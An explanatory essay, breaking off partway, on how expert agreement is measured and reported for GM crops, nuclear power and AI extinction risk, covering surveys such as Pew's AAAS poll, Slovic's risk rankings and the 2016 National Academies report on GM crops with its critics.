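# Expert agreement on GM crops, nuclear power and AI catastrophic risk

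## The comparison and the ways of measuring expert agreement

Governments take advice from scientists about possible harm to the public from genetically modified (GM) crops, nuclear power and artificial intelligence (AI). A GM crop is one whose genetic material scientists have changed by genetic engineering. Scientific bodies largely agree that eating approved GM crops is as safe as eating conventional ones, and that nuclear power has killed few people for the energy it produces. There is no comparable agreement about the risks of AI. AI researchers surveyed about the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something about as bad, gave answers from 0% to 100%.

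Many people hold that policy on GM crops and nuclear power should follow the experts and not public fear. Some of them go on to say that policy on AI should follow the experts too, this time against public unconcern. The appeal is to consistency. Someone who tells opponents of GM food to listen to the scientists looks inconsistent if they then wave away the scientists who warn about AI. In steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

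1. On GM crops and nuclear power, experts see less danger than much of the public does, and policy should follow the experts.
2. On AI, experts see more danger than the public does.
3. So policy on AI should follow the experts as well.

The argument is for both deference, which means adopting a belief because experts hold it, without judging the evidence oneself, and expert override, which means setting policy by expert judgment where it conflicts with public opinion. Other people can be accused of inconsistency too. Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, pointed out in *Expert Disagreement* (2017) that the March for Science, a large demonstration that April, invoked scientific consensus on climate change but showed no interest in defending GM foods, pesticides or nuclear plants, on which scientists also differ from the public.

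The problems start at Step 2, because following "the experts" on AI requires experts who agree. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, acknowledge the lack of consensus in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on their book's website. They interpret it as a sign that the field is immature.

The public is also less clearly unconcerned than the argument assumes. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues had 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts rate short scenarios about AI, and the experts saw less risk. Those scenarios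 ranged from medical diagnosis to warfare, so the result doesn't measure views on extinction. They also cite earlier surveys in which most people worried more about jobs than about existential risk. "Unconcern" may be a fair word for how seldom people think about extinction, but they don't seem to reject the warning when a pollster reads it to them.

### Where the contrast between experts and the public comes from

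The idea that experts are level-headed and the public is fearful owes a good deal to the psychologist Paul Slovic. His *Perception of risk* (1987), published in *Science*, described how three lay groups and a group of risk experts ranked 30 activities and technologies. The lay groups were members of the League of Women Voters (a US civic organisation), students, and members of the Active Club, a community service club for business and professional people. Slovic had set out the method earlier with Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein in *Rating the Risks*. Participants ordered the items from least to most risky, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky as the least risky item.

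| Group | Rank of nuclear power (1 = riskiest of 30) | Correlation of risk scores with yearly deaths |
|---|---|---|
| League of Women Voters | 1 | 0.62 |
| Students | 1 | 0.50 |
| Active Club | 8 | 0.56 |
| Experts | 20 | 0.92 |

*Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) takes the correlations from a 1985 paper by Slovic's team. The correlations compare each group's scores with the number of people each activity kills in a year. A value of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation. The experts apparently took "risk" to mean something close to yearly deaths.

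The lay groups considered more than that. Slovic and his co-authors calculated from people's answers about average and disastrous years that almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous. More than a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. Respondents also rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of every scale for qualities such as being involuntary, uncontrollable, unfamiliar and dreaded. The experts rated these qualities similarly, but their ratings were unrelated to their risk scores.

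So the gap between 1st and 20th place is partly a disagreement over what to count. This makes the comparison with AI awkward. Anyone who ranked hazards by yearly deaths, as Slovic's experts did, would have little to count for human extinction. People who want policy to take extinction seriously want disaster potential to count, as it did when the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power.

Slovic's rankings also came from only 15 experts. Wright and colleagues doubt that the same people could have had real expertise in mountain climbing, spray cans and nuclear power, and they note that the instructions let lay participants consider things other than death rates. They add that these experts rated 26 of the 30 items as riskier than any lay group did, which doesn't fit the usual account that experts see less risk than the public. In most later studies experts did see less risk, but the researchers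 rarely checked whose judgments were more accurate. *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The case for nuclear power's safety rests on accident records and radiation studies, so none of this is evidence that nuclear power is dangerous. But the rankings can't support a general rule that experts judge risk accurately, which could then be applied to AI.

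### Committees, polls and numbers

If there is no general rule, we have to look at what the experts on each technology think and how their views were measured. There are three main methods, and people often quote their results as if they were interchangeable.

In a consensus report, an appointed committee reviews the evidence and agrees on common conclusions. The best-known examples are the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). A good report gives its reasons, so an outsider can follow how the committee got from the studies to the conclusion and object to a particular step. But readers learn little about how many experts outside the committee would have signed, or what wording the members gave up to reach agreement. The process also creates some of the agreement. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that a leading AI conference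 take on this work. It argues that the "immense disagreement" among AI experts is no reason not to try, because climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before the IPCC's sustained effort.

An opinion survey polls individual experts on which statements they accept or which policies they favour. It shows how many hold each view, and anonymity makes it easier for them to dissent. But it records few of their reasons, and the result depends on whom the surveyors invited and who replied. Sandman also worries that most expert opinion is second-hand, because experts who haven't read the key studies rely on what other experts say about them. If each expert believes a claim because the others do, counting them adds little evidence for it.

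An extreme example of this is *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026), which put a survey question about AI and extinction to 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Nine in ten answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, much closer agreement than human experts show. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, researchers, forecasters or the like, and Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. They plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, so the 241 answers may contain very few separate opinions.

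A probability estimate is an expert's number for how likely an event is, and it may rest on judgment alone. It is useful because it exposes disagreement that a shared statement can hide. Two people can both call extinction from AI a global priority when one puts the chance at 1% and the other at 60%. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes a case from 2023, when public figures treated a short statement about extinction risk as the uniform view of AI experts, although the experts disagreed deeply.

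It is harder to find out whether the probabilities experts give are accurate. One test is calibration. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of those days. Weather forecasters do very well on this test, and they have had a lot of practice with prompt feedback. Wright and colleagues conclude that experts give valid probabilities when they get such feedback and the question fits what they know. Life-insurance underwriters, whose mistakes may take 20 years to come to light, were not much better than lay people at estimating how often people die of various causes. Wright and colleagues suggest that there may be no feedback at all for major nuclear hazards. There could be no feedback on a forecast of human extinction that came true, because nobody would be left to check it.

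Experts are also unsure of their own estimates. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) repeatedly questioned the same panel about AI's future. They found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. A list of single best guesses omits each expert's uncertainty.

### What the experts are agreeing to

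The instrument matters less than one might think if the claims themselves differ, and on these technologies they do.

"No more harmful than the alternative" is a comparison, so someone can accept that GM food is as safe as conventional food while believing that both carry some risk. The result depends partly on the alternative chosen, because nuclear power may compare differently with coal than with wind. But researchers can usually gather evidence about both options, and an expert can accept the claim without knowing exactly how large either harm is.

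A recommendation to build more nuclear plants depends on safety, cost, waste, the other ways of making electricity and how much weight a person gives each of these. Sandman argues that technical experts deserve no special credibility on questions of values and policy. Support for building more plants is easily confused with a judgement that they are safe. In a 2015 Pew Research Center poll, 88% of US scientists said GM food was safe to eat and 65% favoured more nuclear plants, but only the first figure is about safety.

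AI experts also mix facts and values. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions, see how the group answered, and may then revise their answers. Its 272 participants disagreed about who should bear responsibility for various risks, largely because of differences in values that more data would not settle. They also disagreed about how severe the harms would be. For hazards such as misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend), there is no historical record of how often they occur, so estimates are hard to check.

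A probability estimate isn't a definite claim unless it specifies the event, the time span and the conditions. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman cites some recent estimates of AI risk in a note to his essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic put the chance of extinction at more than 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, but the statement Klainerman cites gives no time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

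These figures can't be compared directly as 10, 50 and 70. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster puts the risk at 70% without regulation and 10% with it, and gives regulation a 50% chance. The overall estimate is then 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%. A second forecaster who agrees on both risks but thinks regulation is 90% likely arrives at 16%, even though the two disagree only about politics.

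### Medians, means and percentiles

A survey that collects probabilities needs a way to summarize them. Suppose nine experts estimate the chance of a disaster, and their answers are 0%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 90%.

The median is the middle answer, 5%, with four experts giving lower answers and four giving higher ones. The mean is the sum divided by nine, which is 171 ÷ 9 = 19%. The size of the highest answers affects the mean but not the median. If the most alarmed expert had said 45% instead of 90%, the mean would fall to 14% and the median would stay at 5%. A percentile is the value at a given position in the list of answers, ordered from lowest to highest. The 25th percentile, a quarter of the way up the list, is 2% here, and the 75th is 20%, so the middle half of the answers runs from 2% to 20%.

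A median alone does not show how closely experts agree. Nine experts who answered 4%, 4%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 6% and 6% would have the same median as the first nine, but they would agree closely. The median of 5% that AI researchers gave for extinction or a similar outcome could have come from either kind of group.

Expert consensus means that the great majority of people qualified to judge a claim agree with it, so whether the first nine experts have a consensus depends on the claim. Eight of the nine (89%) accept that the chance of an AI catastrophe is at least 1%, about the same share as the scientists who called GM food safe. Only four accept that it is at least 10%. One could therefore honestly report either agreement or a split from the same answers.

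### Catastrophe and extinction

How a survey defines the event matters as much as the number it reports. *Existential risk* usually covers extinction, a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and some permanent dystopias. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes that *global catastrophic risk* has no single crisp definition, so each survey sets its own threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population, or over 800 million people today. The institute asked about a catastrophe from any source and, separately, about one that AI directly causes.

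Kauk borrowed a question from a large survey of AI researchers, in which respondents estimate the chance that further progress in AI leads to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Including disempowerment makes the question considerably broader, because a world where everyone is alive but people have permanently lost control of their future to AI would count.

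Extinction in the strict sense is always a catastrophe by the 10% measure, so a consistent forecaster can't give extinction a higher probability than catastrophe. That limit doesn't apply to "extinction or disempowerment", because disempowerment need not kill anyone. An expert could put AI catastrophe at 3% and "extinction or disempowerment" at 10% without contradiction, but the second figure would not be the probability that everyone dies.

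## One survey that asked scientists about both GM food and nuclear power

In September and October 2014, Pew Research Center surveyed 3,748 US members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a general scientific society. Of these members, 88% called GM food safe and 65% favoured more nuclear plants. Pew had asked a representative sample of 2,002 US adults the same questions by telephone that August.

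| Answer | AAAS members | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| GM food is generally safe to eat | 88% | 37% |
| GM food is generally unsafe to eat | 11% | 57% |
| Favour building more nuclear plants | 65% | 45% |
| Oppose building more nuclear plants | 33% | 51% |

The 51-point gap on GM food was the widest among the 13 issues Pew compared. The gap on nuclear plants was 20 points.

The scientists' support varied by technology. Only 32% wanted more offshore oil drilling, compared with 52% of the public, and 68% thought food grown with pesticides was safe, well below the figure for GM food. They were also sometimes more worried than the public. For example, 82% expected population growth to become a major problem because food and resources would run short, compared with 59% of the public. So it would not be unusual in itself if AI experts turned out to be more worried than the public.

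### Who answered

AAAS staff invited 19,984 randomly sampled members to take the survey, and 18.8% completed it, according to Pew Research Center's *An Elaboration of AAAS Scientists’ Views* (2015). Pew gives a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points, which covers sampling error but not the possibility that members who didn't respond think differently from those who did. Pew adjusted the results for characteristics such as membership type, but this can't fully correct for a difference in opinions.

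A rough calculation that ignores those adjustments shows how much this could matter. If only 50% of all members considered GM food safe, about 41% of the people who didn't reply would have to hold that view, less than half the rate among those who did. That is hard to believe. If only 50% of all members supported nuclear plants, about 47% of the people who didn't reply would have to be in favour. That seems unlikely too, but the difference between those who replied and those who didn't would be much smaller.

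A more serious limit is that AAAS members are not specialists in either subject. Anyone can join. Half of those who answered gave their main field as biology, medicine or agriculture, 72% had a doctorate, and a quarter had no job (many were presumably retired). Pew published the answers by discipline:

| Main field | Members | GM food safe | Favour more nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical sciences (including agriculture) | 1,802 | 91% | 62% |
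| Chemistry | 429 | 88% | 71% |
| Earth sciences | 270 | 83% | 66% |
| Engineering | 243 | 88% | 75% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 182 | 82% | 69% |
| Physics and astronomy | 328 | 89% | 79% |
| Social science, history and policy | 333 | 79% | 57% |
| Other | 158 | 84% | 61% |

The margins of error are between 5 and 8 points for every field except biomedical sciences, so small differences between fields mean little. Large majorities in every discipline agreed about GM food. The largest was among biomedical scientists, whose field is closest to the subject, and the share rose to 92% among those with a doctorate and a full-time job. The lowest share was 79%, among scientists in social science, history and policy, which matched the highest level of agreement about nuclear plants, found among physicists and astronomers.

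Pew also split the answers by employer, which allows a crude check on whether industry money produces the agreement, as critics of GM crops sometimes suspect. Members who worked in business were, if anything, slightly less likely than those at universities to call GM food safe (87% against 89%). If agreement came mainly from being on a company's payroll, one would expect the opposite. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, though, because companies also fund university research.

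Even the biomedical figure includes people who don't study food safety, since the category covers surgeons and neuroscientists as well as plant geneticists. Pew Research Center cautions that members in a relevant discipline may have no special expertise in GM food. Most members presumably relied on what other scientists had told them, which is Sandman's worry about second-hand opinion. Agreement on population growth was almost as high as on GM food, at 82%, though that question called for a prediction about world resources and few of those answering can have studied the subject. A high percentage in a poll of general scientists shows that a belief is widespread among them, but whether it is well founded depends on the research behind it.

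For nuclear power, it isn't even obvious which discipline's opinion should count most. Physicists and engineers were the most favourable and arguably understand reactors best, but an astronomer has no particular knowledge of reactor accidents. The decision to build a plant also depends on costs and alternatives, which physicists don't usually study. The survey can't show whether physicists favour nuclear power because they know more about it or because people who like such technologies become physicists.

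### What the two questions asked

Pew asked members whether it is "generally safe or unsafe to eat genetically modified foods". On nuclear power, it asked whether they favoured or opposed building more plants to generate electricity, but not whether nuclear power is safe.

There is some direct evidence, though from the public rather than scientists, that people answer the nuclear question for reasons other than safety. In spring 2025, Pew asked US adults to give the main reason for their view in their own words. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* reports that 40% of supporters said nuclear power was clean or low-carbon, and only 13% said it was safe. Safety mattered much more to opponents, 44% of whom named it as their main concern. If scientists reason similarly, most of the 65% had a main reason other than safety.

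The only comparison over time has the same problem. When Pew surveyed AAAS members in 2009, 70% favoured more nuclear plants, five points more than in 2014. The Fukushima accident in Japan happened between the two surveys, in 2011, but Pew didn't ask members for their reasons, so the surveys don't show whether the accident caused the drop. A scientist could have turned against new plants because of their cost without thinking them any more dangerous.

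The 65% is not a consensus, since a third of the members were opposed. It also doesn't measure views on safety, so it can't show whether scientists are divided over how much harm nuclear power does or agree that it is harmless.

The GM question is much closer to the claim people want to settle, but "generally safe" is vague. It has no stated point of comparison, whereas the National Academies committee that reported in 2016 compared GM crops with conventionally bred ones. It also leaves out effects on the environment and on farmers, so someone could answer "safe" and still oppose growing the crops.

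### Public opinion since 2014

The 2014 figure for public support of nuclear power is out of date. Support for building more nuclear power plants was 43% in 2020, about the same as in 2014, but rose to 59% in Pew's 2025 survey of 5,085 adults. It rose by about the same amount among Democrats and Republicans. Men are still much more likely than women to be in favour (74% compared with 44%).

Other polls show the same trend. In Gallup's March 2026 poll, 46% of Americans wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, the highest share since Gallup began asking this in 2013. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* reports that 53% would oppose a nuclear plant in their own area and 45% would favour it, a narrower gap than between 2001 and 2007, when opponents led by at least 13 points each time Gallup asked. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting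 Views on Energy Issues* (2026) reports that 54% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats want the federal government to encourage nuclear power, up from 42% and 32% in 2022.

High support is not entirely new. In 2025 Gallup found 61% in favour of nuclear energy. *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support*, from the American Nuclear Society (a professional body), notes that this was one point below the record set in 2010, the year before Fukushima.

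In 2025, 59% of the US public favored building more nuclear plants, only six points below the 65% of scientists who did in 2014, though scientists' views may have changed since. The US public is therefore no longer well described as anti-nuclear, in contrast to pro-nuclear scientists. Supporters of new plants can now appeal to a national majority instead of arguing for overriding public opinion, except perhaps in the places where the plants would go.

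Opinion on GM food seems to have changed much less, though later polls worded the question differently, so the trend is hard to judge. In 2018 Pew asked people to compare GM food with other food, and 49% said it was worse for health while 44% said it was neither better nor worse (Genetic Literacy Project, *Half of Americans believe GMOs pose health risks*, 2018). In February 2026 researchers at Purdue University asked US adults whether they agreed that GM food is safe to eat, and 33% of retired people and 39% of others agreed (Balagtas, Hubbell and colleagues, *Consumer Food Insights*, 2026). The average, weighted by the size of the two groups, is about 37%, the same as Pew's figure in 2014.

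The match is partly luck. Purdue used an online panel that people sign up for, and not agreeing that a food is safe is a weaker answer than calling it unsafe. Respondents also may not have thought carefully about their answers. In the same survey, 24% of retired people and 31% of others agreed that food containing deoxyribonucleic acid is unsafe to eat. This is the full name for DNA, which is in almost everything people eat.

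### Telling people that scientists agree

Many Americans apparently don't know what scientists think about GM food. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Majority of Americans still unaware of scientific consensus* (2016) reports a telephone survey of 1,008 adults in May 2016, in which only one in five agreed that scientists had found no risks to human health from eating it.

Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, tested this on 696 psychology students in New Zealand, most of them women and most about 19 years old. They randomly assigned the students to five groups. Two groups read a one-sentence message saying that a recent survey showed either 97% or 63% of food scientists agreeing that GM food is safe to eat. Another two read the equivalent message about climate scientists and human-caused climate change, and a control group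 read no message. All the students estimated the level of agreement among scientists on both subjects before and after the messages, with a science quiz in between to distract them. They then rated their own beliefs on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Message about GM food | Students | Average estimate before | Average estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of food scientists agree | 131 | 57% | 87% |
| 63% of food scientists agree | 136 | 64% | 64% |
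| No message | 122 | 57% | 58% |

The students initially assumed much less agreement than Pew had found among AAAS members. Some may just have been guessing, since the slider started at 50%. Reading the 97% message raised their estimate by 30 points but had a smaller effect on their own beliefs. The average score for belief that GM food is safe was 4.02 in the control group and 4.37 in the group that read the message. The scale's midpoint is 4, so the message moved the average from neutral to slightly favourable. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the message had no effect.

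The 63% message was meant to show what happens when people hear that agreement is low. It failed because 63% was almost exactly what those students already assumed on average, and Kerr and Wilson left the group out of their analysis of beliefs. Individual estimates did change, though. Their standard deviation (a measure of spread) fell from 24 points before the message to 9 afterwards, so students who had assumed near-total agreement must have lowered their estimates while others raised theirs.

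On climate change, the low figure did lower the average estimate of agreement as intended, from 79% to 67%. Yet the students' belief in human-caused climate change was 5.44, the same as in the control group. The high figure didn't noticeably change that belief either, perhaps because the students were already fairly convinced. The low-figure result is the closest the experiment comes to the situation with AI, where an honest message would have to say that experts are split. It suggests that hearing of a split need not change people's minds, but the evidence is thin because the students read only a single sentence and already held a firm view.

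Other experiments on GM food give mixed results. An earlier pair of studies by Graham Dixon, which Kerr and Wilson describe, used a figure of 90% for scientific agreement. The message raised people's estimates of that agreement but had no overall effect on whether they thought GM food safe, and it worked better on people who already liked the idea. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands studied 1,500 Americans who thought GM food less healthy, and found that learning of the consensus could help correct that belief. This account comes from ISAAA's *"Scientific Consensus" Counters False Beliefs on GM Foods, Study* (2021), a summary from an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology. Repeating or explaining the message might have more effect than a single sentence.

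These findings are about whether people defer to experts, which is a separate question from whether they should. Kerr and Wilson chose 97% for the GM message only to match the figure for climate change. They say it probably isn't the real level of agreement on GM food, and in 2018 they described that level as not yet measured. The students still moved towards the 97% figure. If the invented survey had reported that 97% of food scientists thought GM food dangerous, many of the students might have moved the other way, and nothing in the message would have helped them tell which survey to believe.

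## GM crops: the 2016 National Academies report and its critics

The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) is one of the fullest explanations of why scientists consider GM food safe. The National Academies are private, non-profit bodies that advise the US government on science. In 2014 they appointed a committee to review two decades of evidence about the benefits and harms of GM crops.

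### How the committee worked

The Academies chose 20 volunteers from several hundred nominees. The chair, Fred Gould, studies insects, and the other members came from fields such as toxicology, plant breeding, food science, law and sociology. Two people resigned around the time of the first meeting. The Academies then added three members, partly in response to public comments on the committee's make-up.

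The committee heard 80 speakers at three public meetings and 15 webinars, and read more than 700 comments and documents from the public. It also examined almost 900 publications, according to the National Academies' news release. The speakers included prominent critics of GM crops, such as Gilles-Éric Séralini, a French biologist who had reported tumours in rats fed GM maize. Anonymous reviewers read the draft report, and the committee had to answer each of their comments.

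Some critics doubt that the committee was independent. In HealthyWomen's *Genetically Modified Crops Are Safe, Analysis Finds* (2016), the campaign group Food & Water Watch complains about industry funding and "pro-GMO scientists". The US Department of Agriculture, three charitable funds and the Academies themselves sponsored the study. Sponsors could nominate members but couldn't choose them or see the report before its approval. The committee identified no conflicts of interest among its members, but Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab, writing in *PLOS ONE* in 2017, counted six members with financial conflicts that the report didn't disclose. Outsiders can at least check the committee's reasoning, because the report explains it at length and the committee published what it could find about who had funded the health studies it cited.

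### What the health evidence could detect

Ordinary crops contain natural poisons, and conventional breeding can increase them. In the 1980s, Sweden banned a conventionally bred potato variety because it contained too much of one such poison. The committee therefore compared the risks of GM foods with those of their conventional counterparts instead of asking whether GM foods were free of risk.

The first kind of evidence is chemical composition. A developer grows the GM crop beside a nearly identical conventional one and compares their nutrients and known toxins. Dow measured 62 components in a soybean engineered to survive two herbicides and found statistically significant differences in 16. If each test had a 5% false-positive rate, chance alone would produce about three differences on average (0.05 × 62 = 3.1), so some of the 16 were presumably real. But the differences were small, and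 Dow judged them harmless because the averages fell within the range found in other soybeans.

This method can find changes only in substances that someone decided to measure. Newer techniques measure thousands of molecules at once, so they would be more likely to reveal an unexpected change. In most of the comparisons the National Academies committee examined, the differences found with these techniques were small compared with the variation among conventional crops.

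Feeding trials can in principle catch an unexpected change, because the animals eat the whole food, but they are not very sensitive. A toxicologist testing a single chemical can give a rat many times the human dose, but a rat can only eat so much maize. In typical trials, the crop made up 10–60% of the rats' diet for 28 or 90 days. With the standard 10 males and 10 females per group, a trial should detect a difference of about one standard deviation. The committee estimated that the smallest increase in white blood cells one rat trial could reliably detect was about 25%, if the food affected both sexes equally.

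A Danish-led experiment shows how hard it can be to interpret a negative result. The researchers engineered rice to produce a kidney-bean protein known to be toxic and fed it to rats for 90 days. They found no meaningful harm from the rice alone, but when they added a high dose of the purified protein, the rats' stomachs, intestines and pancreases changed. Either the trial was too small to detect harm from the rice alone, or the protein in the rice was harmless in that form and amount.

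Feeding trials can also give false alarms, because researchers measure many things in each animal. With 20 independent measurements and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one spurious difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Many trials reported statistically significant differences, mostly of 10–30%, and the researchers usually called them biologically unimportant without saying how large a difference would have mattered. The committee criticised this and wanted researchers to decide beforehand what size of difference would matter. It also wanted public money for independent studies to follow up unclear results.

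Despite these weaknesses, the committee concluded that the trials together gave enough evidence that GM food had not harmed the animals. This conclusion is reasonable if real harm would tend to recur in the same organs across trials, while false alarms would be scattered. But it does not rule out effects too small for any of the trials to detect.

Livestock records cover far more animals. In a review, Van Eenennaam and Young compared US records from 1983 to 2011, a period in which farmers switched from feed with no GM ingredients to mostly GM feed. The animals' health and their efficiency at turning feed into weight had, if anything, improved steadily, probably because of better farming. Farmers would have noticed a feed that made their animals ill or stunted their growth. However, they slaughter most livestock young, so these records are of little use for detecting diseases of old age.

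The committee had no long-term studies that directly compared people who ate GM food with people who didn't, so it used national disease statistics. US farmers began growing GM soybean and maize in 1996, and people in western Europe have eaten much less GM food, so a harmful effect might show up as a change in disease rates in North America after 1996 that didn't occur in western Europe.

| Condition | Trend in North America | Comparison with Europe |
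|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Some types rose and others fell, with no obvious change after 1996 | Generally similar |
| Coeliac disease | Rising since before 1996 | Similar rise in the UK |
| Autism | Steep rise in diagnoses from the early 1990s | Similar rise in the UK |
| Food allergy | Rising | UK hospital admissions rising at about the same rate |
| Obesity | Rose until about 2009, no faster after 1996 | None given |
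| Chronic kidney disease | About 12% of US adults in 1988–1994, 14% in 1999–2004, then little change | None given |

A large effect that appeared within a few years would probably have stood out, but an increase of one or two per cent or a cancer that takes decades to develop would not. Something else that improved health in North America could also have hidden some harm. Another reason to doubt a link with coeliac disease is that gluten from wheat, rye and barley triggers it, and nobody was growing GM versions of these grains commercially.

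Regulators check for allergies separately. Researchers abandoned one GM soybean before it went on sale because blood serum from people with nut allergies reacted to a protein from an added Brazil nut gene. But no test can reliably predict allergies to a protein that people have never eaten. A 2004 Academies report had called for allergy testing after GM foods go on sale, and the 2016 committee found that nobody had taken steps towards it.

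### What the committee concluded

The committee found "no substantiated evidence of a difference in risks to human health" between the GM crops then on sale and conventionally bred crops. It added that any new food, GM or not, might have subtle good or bad health effects that even careful study would miss.

The finding also covers only a few products. According to the National Academies summary, nearly all the data came from maize, soybean and cotton with one or both of two traits. One is herbicide resistance, which lets farmers spray a field and kill only the weeds. The other is insect resistance, usually from a gene of the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that makes the plant produce a protein poisonous to certain pests. The finding therefore doesn't establish whether crops with other traits are safe, such as Golden Rice, which was engineered to supply a nutrient that the body turns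 into vitamin A and was still in field tests in 2016.

Some members of the public had asked the committee to endorse GM crops outright and others had asked it to denounce them, but it declined to do either. It argued that different traits probably have different effects, and that a crop's effects can vary with the local pests and with whether farmers can get credit. It thought regulators should look at a new plant's characteristics, whether or not breeders had used genetic engineering. It saw no health reason to make GM labels compulsory, but said the decision also involved questions of value that a technical assessment couldn't settle.

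The report was more guarded about environmental effects. It found no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused environmental problems, but warned that long-term changes are often too complex for firm conclusions. For example, glyphosate, the herbicide that most GM crops are engineered to survive, kills the milkweed that monarch butterfly caterpillars eat. Studies up to March 2016 hadn't shown that this caused the butterfly's decline, but researchers hadn't agreed that glyphosate played no part.

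Some effects were clearer. Farmers sprayed less insecticide on Bt maize and cotton, and fields of Bt crops tended to have more kinds of insects than sprayed conventional fields. But weeds in many places had evolved resistance to glyphosate. The committee also found no sign in US statistics that GM crops had made yields rise faster than before, although some advocates say they have.

### Other scientific bodies

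Many other organisations have reached a similar conclusion about food safety. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* (Quemada, 2022) lists the World Health Organization, the Royal Society, the American Medical Association, the Society of Toxicology and the AAAS, among others. The AAAS board stated in 2012 that food with ingredients from GM crops is "no riskier" to eat than the same food made from conventionally bred crops.

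The organisations that made these endorsements drew on much of the same research, so their agreement mainly shows that different groups of reviewers interpreted it similarly.

### The claim that there is no consensus

The best-known dissent, *No scientific consensus on GMO safety*, began as an online statement in 2013. It came from the European Network of Scientists for Social and Environmental Responsibility (ENSSER), an association critical of GM crops. By December 2013 more than 300 people had signed, including scientists, physicians, social scientists and specialists in law and risk assessment. Academics needed a doctorate or equivalent and lawyers needed a law degree, but signatories didn't have to be specialists in food safety.

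*No scientific consensus on GMO safety* argues that the evidence is too scarce and contradictory to show whether GM crops are safe. It doesn't claim that they are dangerous. The journal version, by Hilbeck, Binimelis and 13 colleagues (2015), appeared more than a year before the Academies' report.

One of their objections is that most feeding trials are too short to detect long-term harm. Antoniou and Robinson (2017) report in *Cornell Alliance for Science Evaluation of Consensus on Genetically Modified Food Safety* that the French food safety agency looked for long-term studies of herbicide-resistant GM crops comparable to Séralini's and found only two. In one, mice fed GM soy showed more signs of liver ageing, and in the other, rats showed no apparent harm. Antoniou and Robinson complain that reviewers dismissed the mouse study for weaknesses they tolerated in studies with reassuring results.

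The Academies' committee agreed with much of this criticism. It also knew of other long trials, some spanning three or four generations of animals. In many of these, the GM and conventional feed came from different varieties or places, so nobody could tell whether genetic engineering had caused the differences in the animals. Such flaws are a reason to distrust a study's alarming results as well as its reassuring ones. The critics therefore have a stronger case for better trials than for the claim that existing trials have found harm.

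Antoniou and Robinson also argue that if even 10% of studies found a problem, that would show there is no consensus. They compare this to an aircraft that fails 10% of its tests. But because feeding trials produce false alarms, some would find differences even if every GM food were harmless. The important question is whether better trials find the same differences.

Hilbeck and colleagues also object that nobody has studied the health of people who eat GM food, and that nobody could trace who ate it in North America because it wasn't labeled. This was largely right, which is why the committee had to rely on national trends. Those trends provide some evidence against a large effect, but they can't replace a study that follows individual people.

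Critics also say that advocates exaggerate what scientific bodies have said. A Royal Society of Canada panel called it "scientifically unjustifiable" to presume GM foods safe without rigorous testing, and the British Medical Association wrote that it couldn't yet dismiss safety concerns completely. The American Medical Association saw "a small potential for adverse events" and supported requiring companies to notify regulators before selling GM crops. The Canadian and British statements date from 2001 and 2004, before much of the research that the Academies reviewed. A scientific body can also demand tests for each new crop while believing that the crops already tested are as safe as conventional ones.

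Hilbeck and colleagues base a similar argument on international agreements that provide for safety assessments of GM organisms, including the Cartagena Protocol, which 166 governments have ratified. But governments can require an assessment without knowing what the result will be.

They add that the AAAS board may not have spoken for its members. That was a fair point at the time, but in the survey Pew published afterwards, 88% of AAAS members called GM food safe.

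GMWatch, a campaign site that Robinson edits, accused the Academies' report of leaving out findings of harm in animals. The health chapter does discuss some of them, including differences in the livers and kidneys of rats fed Bt maize for three generations and the tumours Séralini reported.

### The Séralini study

Séralini and his colleagues published their study in *Food and Chemical Toxicology* in September 2012. For two years they had given rats a herbicide-resistant GM maize (NK603), a glyphosate weedkiller (Roundup), or both. They reported more tumours, earlier deaths, and liver and kidney damage. Photographs of rats with large tumours appeared around the world.

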